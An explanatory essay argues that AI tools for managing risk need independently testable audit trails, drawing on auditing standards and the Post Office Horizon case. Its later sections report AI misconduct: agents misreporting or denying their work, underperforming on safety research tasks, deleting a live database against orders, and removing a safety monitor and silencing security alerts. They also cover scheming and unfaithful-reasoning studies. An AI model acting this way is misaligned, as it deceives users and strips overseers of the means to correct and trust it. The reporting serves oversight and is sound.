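# AI systems that produce their own audit trail: why risk management depends on it and how such systems are designed

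## Audit trails, assertions and evidence

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system did and who authorised it that lets an outsider reconstruct events and test the record itself. Accountants keep audit trails to trace a figure in the annual accounts back to the invoices behind it. Hospitals keep them to show who opened a patient's file, and securities regulators use them to follow an order from the broker who receives it to the trade that completes it. AI systems now do a good deal of work for which people expect such a record, such as screening payments for fraud, scoring loan applicants and checking transactions against legal rules. They can also produce fluent written claims to have done this work.

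The idea that an AI system must be able to produce its own audit trail to serve as a risk management tool has no single author and circulates in various wordings among auditors, regulators and researchers.

Risk management is a repeated cycle. A firm identifies what could go wrong, measures how likely it is and how much harm it would do, treats the risk (by avoiding, reducing, insuring against or accepting it) and monitors whether the treatment works. The results inform the next round. A risk management tool is any system whose output people rely on somewhere in that cycle. Smoke alarms fit this definition, and most of them record nothing, so the principle is too strong if it covers every tool. It is more convincing for tools whose failures nobody notices at the time.

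People who state the principle mean one of two things. Some mean that an AI system a firm uses to manage risk, such as a fraud screen or a compliance checker, must leave a trail before anyone relies on its output. Others mean that a firm can manage the risks any AI system creates only if the system leaves a trail. The logging duty in the EU AI Act fits this broader version. So does an invented case in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), in which a bank's chat assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later call unsuitable. The assistant creates a risk for the bank rather than managing one, and the bank cannot investigate without knowing which version of the model was live that day and who approved it.

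The main subject here is the first reading, AI as the tool. The two readings overlap in practice, because a tool that screens payments can also send money to the wrong place.

### An agent that screens invoices

Suppose a company pays a few hundred suppliers a month. The law forbids it to pay anyone on a sanctions list, a government's register of people and organisations that others may not do business with. The company gives the screening to an agent, an AI model that takes actions through software tools over several steps with limited human direction. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. For each invoice, the agent reads the supplier's name, searches the list and either releases the payment or holds it for a person to review. When it releases a payment, it reports "checked, no match, released".

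That report may be true, but the model could have written the same words after an inadequate check, or none. The search might have timed out, and the model might have taken an empty reply for a clean one. The model might have searched for the parent company and missed the subsidiary that gets the money. The copy of the sanctions list might have been a month old. Or the model might not have searched at all. A manager who reads only the report cannot tell these cases apart, and a sanctions breach may go unnoticed until a bank or an investigator finds it.

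### Logs and audit trails

Most software already keeps logs, which are automatically written lists of events that programmers mostly use to find faults. The harness in the invoice example might write a line with a time, the name of the search tool and the word "ok". That is enough for an engineer checking whether the search service was running, but an auditor would want to know which supplier the agent searched for, who authorized the payment and whether anyone could have edited the line since.

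A log is an audit trail only if it is complete enough, attributable and protected. It is complete enough if it includes the events that bear on the decision, which can be missing even from a huge log. It is attributable if each entry identifies the person or component that acted. Protecting it usually means making it tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected even if nothing prevents them.

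Ojewale and colleagues ask for much the same, and add that reviewers must be able to query the record and that it must include approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside the technical data. Including approvals matters because in many current deployments, they write, the relevant facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A company in that position cannot put together a timeline, even though it has many logs.

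Saving the conversation does not solve this. An article from ISACA, the professional association for information-systems auditors, calls a stored prompt and answer a transcript. It gives the example of an internal assistant that accurately answers a question about executive pay from someone who had no right to the data. The failure was in retrieval and permission checking, but a transcript would show only the question, the answer and the time. It would not show which files the assistant retrieved or whether any permission check ran.

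### What auditors accept as evidence

Financial auditors have long worked on a similar problem, because the people they audit assure them that the books are right. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt with small local changes. Two of them, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 580 on written statements from management, are directly relevant to the invoice agent.

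A company that publishes accounts makes assertions, most of them implicit. A line that puts inventory at €4 million asserts both that the inventory exists and that €4 million is the right value. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the standard, warns auditors not to treat evidence for one assertion as evidence for the other. Counting the crates shows that the inventory exists, but not what it is worth. More broadly, an assertion is any statement by a person or a system that something is so, not yet supported by anything independent of its source. For example, "Checked, no match, released" contains three assertions.

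Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to test an assertion. Under ISA 500 it has to be sufficient, which is a matter of quantity, and appropriate, which is a matter of quality and covers both relevance and reliability. More of it may not make up for poor quality. The IAASA text gives auditors some rules of thumb on reliability:

- Evidence from independent sources outside the company is better than evidence from inside it.
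- Internal records deserve more trust when the controls over their preparation work.
- What the auditor observes directly is better than what the auditor hears about or infers.
- Documents are better than spoken statements, and originals are better than copies.

All of these have exceptions. An outside source may simply not know much about the matter.

The agent's report is weak on most of these counts. It is in writing, but it comes from inside the company and from the component whose work is in question. The closest audit procedure is inquiry, which means asking people who should know. Inquiry can turn up useful information, including errors, but under ISA 500 it is ordinarily not enough on its own to show that the accounts contain no material misstatement or that a control works. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching errors, such as the sanctions check.

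ISA 580 deals with a more formal sort of assertion. Near the end of an audit, the company's leadership signs a letter to the auditor confirming, among other things, that it has recorded all transactions and handed over all the relevant information. The auditor cannot do without this letter. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580* (2011), the New Zealand edition, explains that no amount of other evidence can establish that management has provided everything it agreed to provide. If the leadership refuses to sign those core statements, or the auditor seriously doubts its integrity, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

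The letter is never enough evidence by itself for any matter it covers. Even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect. If the letter conflicts with that evidence, the auditor has to try to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the XRB text requires the auditor to reconsider management's competence and integrity, and to consider how far this casts doubt on everything else management has supplied.

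Both halves of this rule apply reasonably well to the invoice agent. Its report is useful because it gives a reviewer something definite to test, and a conflict between the report and the record is itself a finding. But the reviewer should not check less because the report exists. The IAASB wrote these standards for audits of financial statements, however, so they don't require a company to treat an agent's messages this way. The people who sign a management letter are also personally accountable for it, and a model cannot be, which if anything makes the agent's unsupported statements weaker evidence than a director's.

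#### The revision under way

The proposed revision of ISA 500 fits this argument. On August 5, IAASB (2026) released drafts of ISA 500, ISA 330 and ISA 520. ISA 500 currently defines audit evidence loosely, as any information the auditor uses in reaching a conclusion. The draft replaces this with what a March briefing paper from the Australian standard-setter, AUASB (2026), calls an "input-output model", in which information becomes evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it.

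Auditors would also have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, rather than "consider" them as the current text requires. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary for Australian auditors, lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which attributes matter for the purpose at hand rather than treat the list as a checklist. They would establish reliability by testing the controls over the information or carrying out other procedures on it.

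The draft of ISA 330 has new guidance on how emerging technologies may affect an auditor's view of whether automated controls run consistently. This guidance is relevant to AI agents because an agent may handle two identical invoices differently.

None of these proposals is in force yet. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) is open for comment until December 15, 2026, and the board's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the fourth quarter of 2027. The new rules would take effect about 18 months after approval, so they would first apply to accounting periods beginning around mid-2029.

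### Turning the agent's sentence into evidence

For the invoice agent, four recorded items would do most of the work.

| Item | What the record holds | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The name and other details exactly as the agent sent them | Compare them with the invoice and with the account that received the money |
| List version | The edition of the sanctions list that the search ran against | Get the same edition and run the search again |
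| Reply | The response exactly as it came back | Tell "no results" from an error or a timeout |
| Time | The moment of the search and the moment of release | Confirm that the search came first and that the list was current |

The query needs more care than it usually gets. A name from Arabic or Russian can be spelled several ways in Latin letters, and screening software typically accepts near matches only above a set score. If the search uses the wrong spelling or the minimum score is too high, a "no match" result is weak evidence that the person is not listed, even if it is reported accurately.

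Under the draft definition, these four items are still only inputs. They become evidence when someone applies audit procedures to them, and ISA 500 already names those procedures. Running the search again on the same edition of the list is reperformance. Asking the screening service's operator for its own copy of the query is external confirmation, probably the strongest single test available, since neither the agent nor its owner controls the answer. It also matters who recorded the items, because if the model typed all four into its closing message, the company has little more than a longer assertion.

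However good the agent's record of searches is, it cannot reveal a payment that went out without a search. To find one, a reviewer has to start from the bank's list of payments and look for the search that should belong to each. ISA 500 gives a similar example about unpaid bills. An auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts won't find the missing ones by testing those in the ledger, and has to start from later payments or suppliers' statements instead.

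### How the idea developed

Two papers brought the demand for machines to keep their own records into AI research in 2017. In "The Case for an Ethical Black Box", Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and internal states so that investigators could work out after an accident what the machine had done and why. "Accountable Algorithms", by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, dealt with decisions about people, such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. It argued that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its users to account. It preferred cryptographic methods that would let an agency commit to a decision rule in advance and later prove, without revealing the rule, that it had applied that same rule to a given case. Unlike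 an accident record, this proof is meant to show that the procedure was regular even when nothing has gone wrong.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, brought audit trails into the wider debate on AI governance in 2020. It recommended that standards bodies work with universities and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. By 2026 audit practitioners were making the point more bluntly. The ISACA article argues that review boards and published principles state intentions but prove nothing about how a system behaved at a given moment. It says a trail should show who started a request, what data the system used and with what permission, which safeguards were in force, and which model and configuration were active. None of this, it adds, requires understanding how the model works internally. The article is an opinion piece based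 on one illustrative case, so it is better evidence of what auditors have begun to ask for than of what such trails achieve. That case also concerns an ordinary office assistant as a source of risk, so the argument for AI that manages risk needs separate support.

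## Why managing risk needs a record of what the system did

People tend to state the principle in a single sentence, which hides the steps. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Risk management is a cycle, and each round depends on knowing what happened in the one before.
2. Every tool in the cycle fails sometimes, and some failures stay hidden at the time.
3. To deal with hidden failures, a firm has to find out what the tool did in particular cases, which version was running and who authorized it.
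4. The tool's own statement that it did its job cannot settle these questions.
5. The firm therefore needs a record that someone else can test, and a system that cannot produce one cannot serve as a risk management tool.

Few people dispute that risk management is a cycle. The argument for keeping a record also assumes that failures can stay hidden. This is true of a sanctions screen, which can miss a match without anyone noticing, but not of a smoke alarm, because people soon notice if it stays silent during a fire. The argument therefore applies only to tools like the sanctions screen.

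An AI tool's own statements about what it did are generally not enough evidence by themselves, for the same reason that auditors don't rely on a letter from management alone. A firm could check a large sample of the statements and, if nearly all were accurate, largely trust the rest. But it would need something to check them against, and it would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed.

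The remaining claim is that a firm needs to know about particular cases. A sceptic could reply that a low overall error rate is enough. Going through the cycle stage by stage is a fair way to test that objection.

### The cycle without a record

A firm without a record may suspect a problem at the identification stage but have no way to investigate it. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical health system whose doctors use an AI assistant to draft visit notes and follow-up plans. Months after launch, the patient safety office notices a cluster of patients whose abnormal test results were followed up late. In many of these cases, the doctor had used the assistant. The assistant may have left out recommendations, or doctors may have stopped reading its drafts closely. To find out which, the office needs to know which version of the assistant drafted each note and how often doctors accepted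 drafts with hardly any edits.

To measure a risk, a firm needs an error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of cases. Without a record of what the system did, it has only a count of the errors that people complained about, which depends on how visible the errors are and how persistent the victims are.

To treat a risk, a firm has to know its cause and find someone with the authority to act on it. If nobody recorded who approved the latest change to the agent, the vendor, the engineers and the compliance department can all blame each other. The firm then has to monitor errors to establish that the treatment worked. A fix should make errors rarer, so the firm needs to count them the same way before and after it.

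### Forty wrong payments

Suppose the company with the invoice agent has now made 10,000 payments. A reviewer searches for every payee again, using the edition of the sanctions list that was current on the day of each payment. The reviewer finds 40 payments that the agent released and should have held, an error rate of 0.4%. Managers might accept that rate, or they might lower the score at which a name counts as a near match, which would catch more of these payments but also hold many legitimate ones.

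The company changed the agent's model partway through, however, and the record includes the version that handled each payment.

| Version | Payments | Wrongly released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| B | 4,000 | 34 | 0.85% |
| Both | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

Version B goes wrong 8.5 times as often as version A. Chance is an implausible explanation, because if the version made no difference, about 16 of the 40 errors would fall among B's payments, and the probability of 34 or more is below one in 100 million. The obvious remedy is now a rollback, putting version A back into service. At A's error rate, B's 4,000 payments would have included about 4 errors instead of 34.

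The company could not have learned any of this from the pooled figure of 0.4%, which is also a bad forecast. If version B stays in service and handles the next 10,000 payments, the company should expect about 85 errors, more than twice the 40 it would expect at the pooled rate.

If the company had switched from A to B overnight, a chart of errors by date might have revealed the problem without any version records, but many firms switch gradually. In Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage example, the bank releases its assistant behind a feature flag, a software switch that turns a version on for only some users, so old and new versions can run side by side for weeks.

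The difference between A and B does not prove that the model caused the errors. If the company tried version B first on its overseas suppliers, whose names are harder to match, the suppliers may account for much of the gap. To check this, the reviewer needs the supplier details for each payment as well as the version.

Checking that the rollback worked takes time, because even at version B's error rate, a run of 400 payments without an error would happen about 3% of the time. After 4,000 payments, there would be about 4 errors if the rollback worked and about 34 if it didn't, a difference that would be hard to miss.

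### The Post Office Horizon case

These numbers are invented. The Post Office scandal in Britain is a real case that tests the same argument, although the software involved did not use AI.

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches. Horizon was an accounting system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, entered their transactions in it. Every four or five weeks they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own figures. Subpostmasters had to put the money in if they were less than £150 short, and could ask for time to pay if they were short by more. Horizon had no way to record a dispute. A branch could not go on trading until the subpostmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures.

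The Post Office used Horizon to detect losses as well as to keep accounts, because it treated each shortfall in the software as missing money and blamed it on theft or carelessness. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. The Post Office and other prosecutors still said or implied that the data was wholly reliable.

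#### The audit data

Horizon kept audit data in a secure store that recorded what happened in each branch, down to the keys that staff pressed. The store was designed so that nobody could alter an entry once it was written. When some 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court, the judge called this data the best available evidence of what had occurred (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). But he noted gaps and duplicate entries in the store, and found that the Post Office did not consult it before deciding how to handle discrepancies.

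Fujitsu held the store, and the Post Office had to request extracts. Fujitsu charged for extracts above a certain number a year, apparently hundreds of pounds each, and some Post Office documents suggest that the price discouraged staff from requesting them. Subpostmasters had access to far less data. They could see their own transaction logs for 42 days (later 60) and print them on till rolls. In disputes, the Post Office relied on management data from a separate reporting system called Credence, which did not record every keystroke.

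A small dispute in Lepton shows how much this mattered. In October 2012 the management data indicated that the subpostmaster there had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. The Post Office charged the branch for the money, and the branch paid. The subpostmaster denied reversing the payment and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then looked at the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Fraser remarked that without the subpostmaster's persistence, the Post Office would have kept money it had no right to.

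#### Remote access

A worse problem was that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, and an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu tried to conceal these powers from the court until shortly before the trial. The Post Office had made misleading public statements about them, though it may not have known their full extent.

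For years, everyone in one Fujitsu support team had an access role that, according to internal documents, they should not have had. The experts agreed that anyone with this role could do more or less anything. Fujitsu has no logs of what its privileged users did before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when these users signed on and off but not what they did in between. The auditors Ernst & Young reported weaknesses in these controls in 2011, but nobody corrected them promptly. One expert counted 2,175 uses of the role between 2009 and 2019. Neither expert could say with any confidence how often staff had used their access to alter branch accounts.

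#### What the court could and could not establish

Fraser ruled in December 2019 that there was a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, but he could not say how many. Fujitsu had not kept full records of the errors that subpostmasters reported or of their causes. For most of Horizon's life, nobody had figures for how many of the Post Office's corrections to branch accounts dealt with the effects of bugs.

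He judged the versions separately. He found that the original system, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement was only slightly better. He found the 2017 version much more reliable, but held that the Post Office could not use its performance as evidence that the earlier versions were reliable. The same reasoning applied in the comparison of versions A and B. His finding on the 2017 version may also need revising, because the Inquiry has received evidence from Fujitsu and current postmasters that casts some doubt on it.

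The Post Office's Horizon system produced an audit trail of what happened at the counter, but this was not enough to manage risk. The people with the most powerful access left almost no record of what they did, and subpostmasters could not get the audit data when the Post Office accused them.

The Inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and that another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists 605 people in England and Wales cleared by the Act as of that May, and 101 more already cleared by the courts. The number cleared by the Act had reached 611 by October, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), a summary of a minister's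 letter to a parliamentary committee. Scotland passed its own law, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* report counts 64 convictions quashed there as of February 2026. By the end of September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

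#### The presumption that computers work correctly

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, consulted on replacing this requirement with the presumption, and the Post Office supported the change. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* quotes its reply, which called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The repeal of section 69 took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

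In theory a defendant can produce that evidence. But Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of bugs no subpostmaster could have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. It cites the lawyer Paul Marshall, who traces the presumption to a belief that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or the operator's own fault. Horizon's bugs, some of which went undiscovered for years, are strong evidence that this belief is false. If it were true, there would be few hidden failures and much less need for audit trails.

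The presumption still applied in February 2026. The Ministry of Justice had asked for views on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and the period for responding has ended. In a House of Lords debate on February 11, 2026, a peer asked the minister what had come of that request (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

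### Objections

The invoice agent needs a record of what it did because its model changes and a wrong payment may never be discovered. Trusting a tool on its results alone is reasonable when the tool stays the same and its mistakes come to light some other way. A hospital can use a blood test without a record of each chemical reaction, for example, because trials have established how often the test is wrong and a missed illness usually becomes apparent.

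Overall statistics are also a poor guide to a disputed case. The Post Office's lawyers suggested at the trial that a subpostmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to lose money to a Horizon bug. Fraser disagreed, and pointed to the many incident reports in Fujitsu's files. The reasoning is also flawed, because bugs can be rare and still cause a large share of shortfalls. Suppose bugs create a false shortfall in one branch account out of 10,000, and theft creates a real one equally often. Horizon's figures would then be right for 99.99% of accounts, yet half of the subpostmasters with a shortfall would have done nothing wrong.

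Another objection is that the record could come from another source, such as the bank or the screening service, which auditors would trust more than anything the agent writes. If "its own audit trail" means one the model writes, the principle is wrong and arguably backwards.

Outside records only cover what the outsider sees, though, so the bank has no record of the sanctions search and the screening service has none of the invoice. The Post Office had plenty of outside data, from banks, the lottery operator and its other clients. When this data did not match Horizon, the Post Office sent the branch a correction, and it sent more than 100,000 of these a year. A mismatch showed that something was wrong, but finding out where took more evidence. Roughly one in four of the corrections that involved the bank Santander and were disputed by subpostmasters turned out to be mistaken.

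An audit trail doesn't control risk by itself. As the trade publication TechTarget notes, a dashboard can show that an agent completed a step, but it can't prove that the agent should have. TechTarget suggests also recording which policy applied, what the human reviewer saw and who owned the final decision. That would help a reviewer judge the step afterwards, but it would not have stopped the payment, and it would do nothing if nobody looked at it. The principle still holds, because it only claims that a record is necessary. A firm also needs people who read the record and have the power to stop the agent.

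Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, raised a deeper objection in "The Audit Society" (1997). He argued that auditing had spread through British public life without much evidence that it worked. Auditors could rarely inspect the work of a hospital or a university directly, so they inspected its systems for checking itself. Organizations learned to produce whatever auditors could check. Sometimes the paperwork stopped reflecting the real work, or the work changed to suit the paperwork. In both cases the audit became a comforting ritual, and when something went wrong, people called for more auditing. The book is an argument about institutions and does not measure how often audits fail, but similar worries have come up about AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on AI accountability, and its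 *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports warnings about rote checklists and "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to make a system look better than it is. The agency still recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems.

Some of the record-keeping around Horizon fits Power's description. Fujitsu staff sometimes closed incident reports with a code blaming the user, even when the report had ruled out user error. They also filled in a fair number of the forms for remote changes to branch data after making the change, and the person who raised the form was often also meant to monitor the work. More forms would not have helped. An auditor learns more about an agent by repeating fifty of its sanctions searches than by confirming that fifty "screening completed" boxes are ticked, which mostly shows that the form was filled in. An auditor can also ask when the record last changed anyone's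 decision. If it never has, either the agent makes very few mistakes or nobody is reading the record.

Finally, records cost money, and an assistant that suggests meeting times does not need an audit trail. NTIA ties the scope of an audit partly to the level of risk, which seems right. This is harder to apply to systems that mostly do small things but occasionally do something serious. In the Horizon trial, the Post Office's lawyers argued that it would be disproportionate to consult the audit store for every correction to a branch's accounts. The claimants' expert and Fraser both agreed. But Fraser could see no good reason not to consult it in a serious dispute, above all in a prosecution. A firm can follow the same policy by recording every case and reading only some of the records. It has to record each case before it knows which ones will matter, because even a £76 phone bill can matter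 if someone's honesty is in question.

### What is left of the principle

The need for a record can be defended only for some AI tools, those whose failures can stay hidden and which either change over time or produce output that people use against particular individuals. A firm cannot manage the risk of such a tool without a record, made at the time, that someone independent of the tool can test. Anyone who disputes a serious decision needs access to the relevant part of that record. The record may come from the tool, the software around it or an outside party, as long as it covers the events that matter.

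A system can be useful for managing risk without writing its own audit trail. Examples include smoke alarms and any agent whose actions an outside recorder captures in full. Having an audit trail is also not enough, since the Post Office prosecuted people without consulting the one in its Horizon system.

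## What an AI system says about its own actions

A self-report is any output from a model about its own actions or reasons. The invoice agent can summarize its work, explain a decision when asked, attach a confidence score to an answer, or write out its reasoning before acting. A company could easily file any of these as a record.

A model's statements about its own actions are assertions because of how it produces them. When the harness sends a search to the sanctions list, ordinary code can write a log entry, which appears only if that code runs. The code may have bugs, but a programmer can test it. A language model writes "checked, no match" by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on what it has read so far and what its training rewarded. A completed search makes that sentence more likely, but so does an instruction to search or a long run of earlier invoices that ended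 with the same words.

### Summaries of work done

An agent writes its summary from its context, the text it can currently read, which usually includes its instructions, its earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. In a long job, the harness may cut or condense the older parts to save space. If a result is missing, nothing forces the agent to leave it out of the summary.

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Human testers and AI agents held more than a thousand conversations with it, and the researchers searched the transcripts for odd behavior. The model had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some. When one user asked for a large random prime number, the model gave a number that was not prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out the error,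 the model blamed a copying mistake and claimed to have lost the original number. In other conversations it claimed to have done calculations on its own laptop. Because the testers were looking for such failures, the study does not show how often ordinary users met them.

o3 may not have been lying. People who write about finding a large prime often mention the program they used, and a model that imitates such writing may add the same kind of detail. Whether it lied makes little difference to a reviewer, because the program did not run in either case.

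OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. Extra training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. However, these models often wrote that they suspected they were being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning text. The low rates may therefore not hold in ordinary work.

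The problem persists in a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when it worked on safety research, it sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes their account of a follow-up experiment, which presented matched coding tasks either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capability work. These figures measure the quality of the work, not the accuracy of the reports, but a manager who read only the reports would have blamed the obstacles for the poor results. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, sees no evidence that the model was being strategic. He thinks it may find the tasks questionable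 and not want to refuse openly.

A report can also be true and still mislead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a check by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor had a model review 731 recorded runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a test of software repair. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Reporting those bugs as "solved" would be accurate in the sense that the repairs passed, but anyone choosing an agent for unfamiliar bugs would want to know whether it had retrieved the repairs or worked them out.

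#### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion but said that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

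This false statement made the situation sound worse than it was. A user who distrusted only an agent's good news would have believed it and might have given up on data that still existed.

#### The false denial at OpenAI

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor during a routine coding job. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent first reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user then asked directly, the agent denied removing it.

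A few days earlier, in a separate job, another agent had silenced alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. Unlike the denial, this statement was true, but it didn't mention the silenced alerts, which the security team needed to know about.

OpenAI has suggested that its agents' disabling of their own monitoring could be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). It is also testing for a tendency to evade monitoring, and admits that it has no satisfying explanation yet. An auditor could establish whether the monitor was still there without waiting for an explanation, by comparing the code before and after the job.

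### Explanations given afterwards

Replit's agent also wrote that it had deleted the database because it panicked. People often give this reason for destructive mistakes, so a model is likely to write it too, which makes it poor evidence of what happened inside the model.

A model keeps no readable log of the calculations behind an earlier choice. When a user asks it to explain that choice, it works mostly from the text of the conversation and writes the kind of account that an outsider with the same transcript might write. Sometimes it has even less information than the outsider. Transluce pointed out that o3 had no access to the reasoning text from its earlier turns, because OpenAI's system dropped that text before the next turn. When a user asked how it had arrived at a number, the model could either state that it had no access to that reasoning or make up an explanation.

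Anthropic's 2025 paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. This was a single small sum, and the tracing method captures only part of what a model does.

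Models may have some real insight into their own workings. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, which is far too low for an auditor to rely on.

If an auditor asks in December why the invoice agent released a payment in March, and the company has changed the agent's model since then, the explanation comes from a model that never handled the payment.

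### Confidence scores

A confidence score can come from several places. The model may write "95% confident" as part of its answer, in which case the number is generated like any other text. Software may instead read the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. Or it may ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the success rate, so that about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test were very well calibrated before the training that turned it into an assistant, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between probability and accuracy. After that training, the gap was 7.4 points. "Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?", by Miao Xiong and colleagues, found that models asked to state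 their confidence in writing mostly chose numbers between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, much as people do in conversation. Those models are old, so a company would have to measure the calibration of its current one.

A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to show a reviewer which actions were wrong. Suppose the invoice agent marks every released payment "99% confident". In the invented figures used earlier, version A released 99.9% of its payments correctly and version B 99.15%. The score would look almost perfectly calibrated for version B, the worse of the two, but it would not help a reviewer find B's 34 wrong payments because all 4,000 would have the same score. A useful score has to be lower for the payments that turn out to be wrong.

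The score also applies only to the answer, not to the work behind it. Very few suppliers are on a sanctions list, so an agent that never searched the list could report 99% confidence that a supplier is "not listed" and nearly always be right.

### Reasoning text

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what a model writes before it answers or acts. There is more reason to treat it as a record than other self-reports, because the model often uses it to do the work. In a long calculation, for example, the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it in later steps. But a model can also do part of the work without writing it down, and training usually rewards the final answer whether or not the text accurately describes how the model reached it.

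Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes two early tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt and then write an argument that rationalized it. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer probably did not depend entirely on the reasoning text.

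#### The hint test

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. When the hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

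The researchers also trained models in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers and choosing those answers earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time. In most of the settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, and they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer.

But a hint can shape an argument without being named in it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava criticized the test on these grounds in July 2026, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The 25% therefore measures how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a hint that had swayed it, and does not show that the other 75% of its reasoning was invented.

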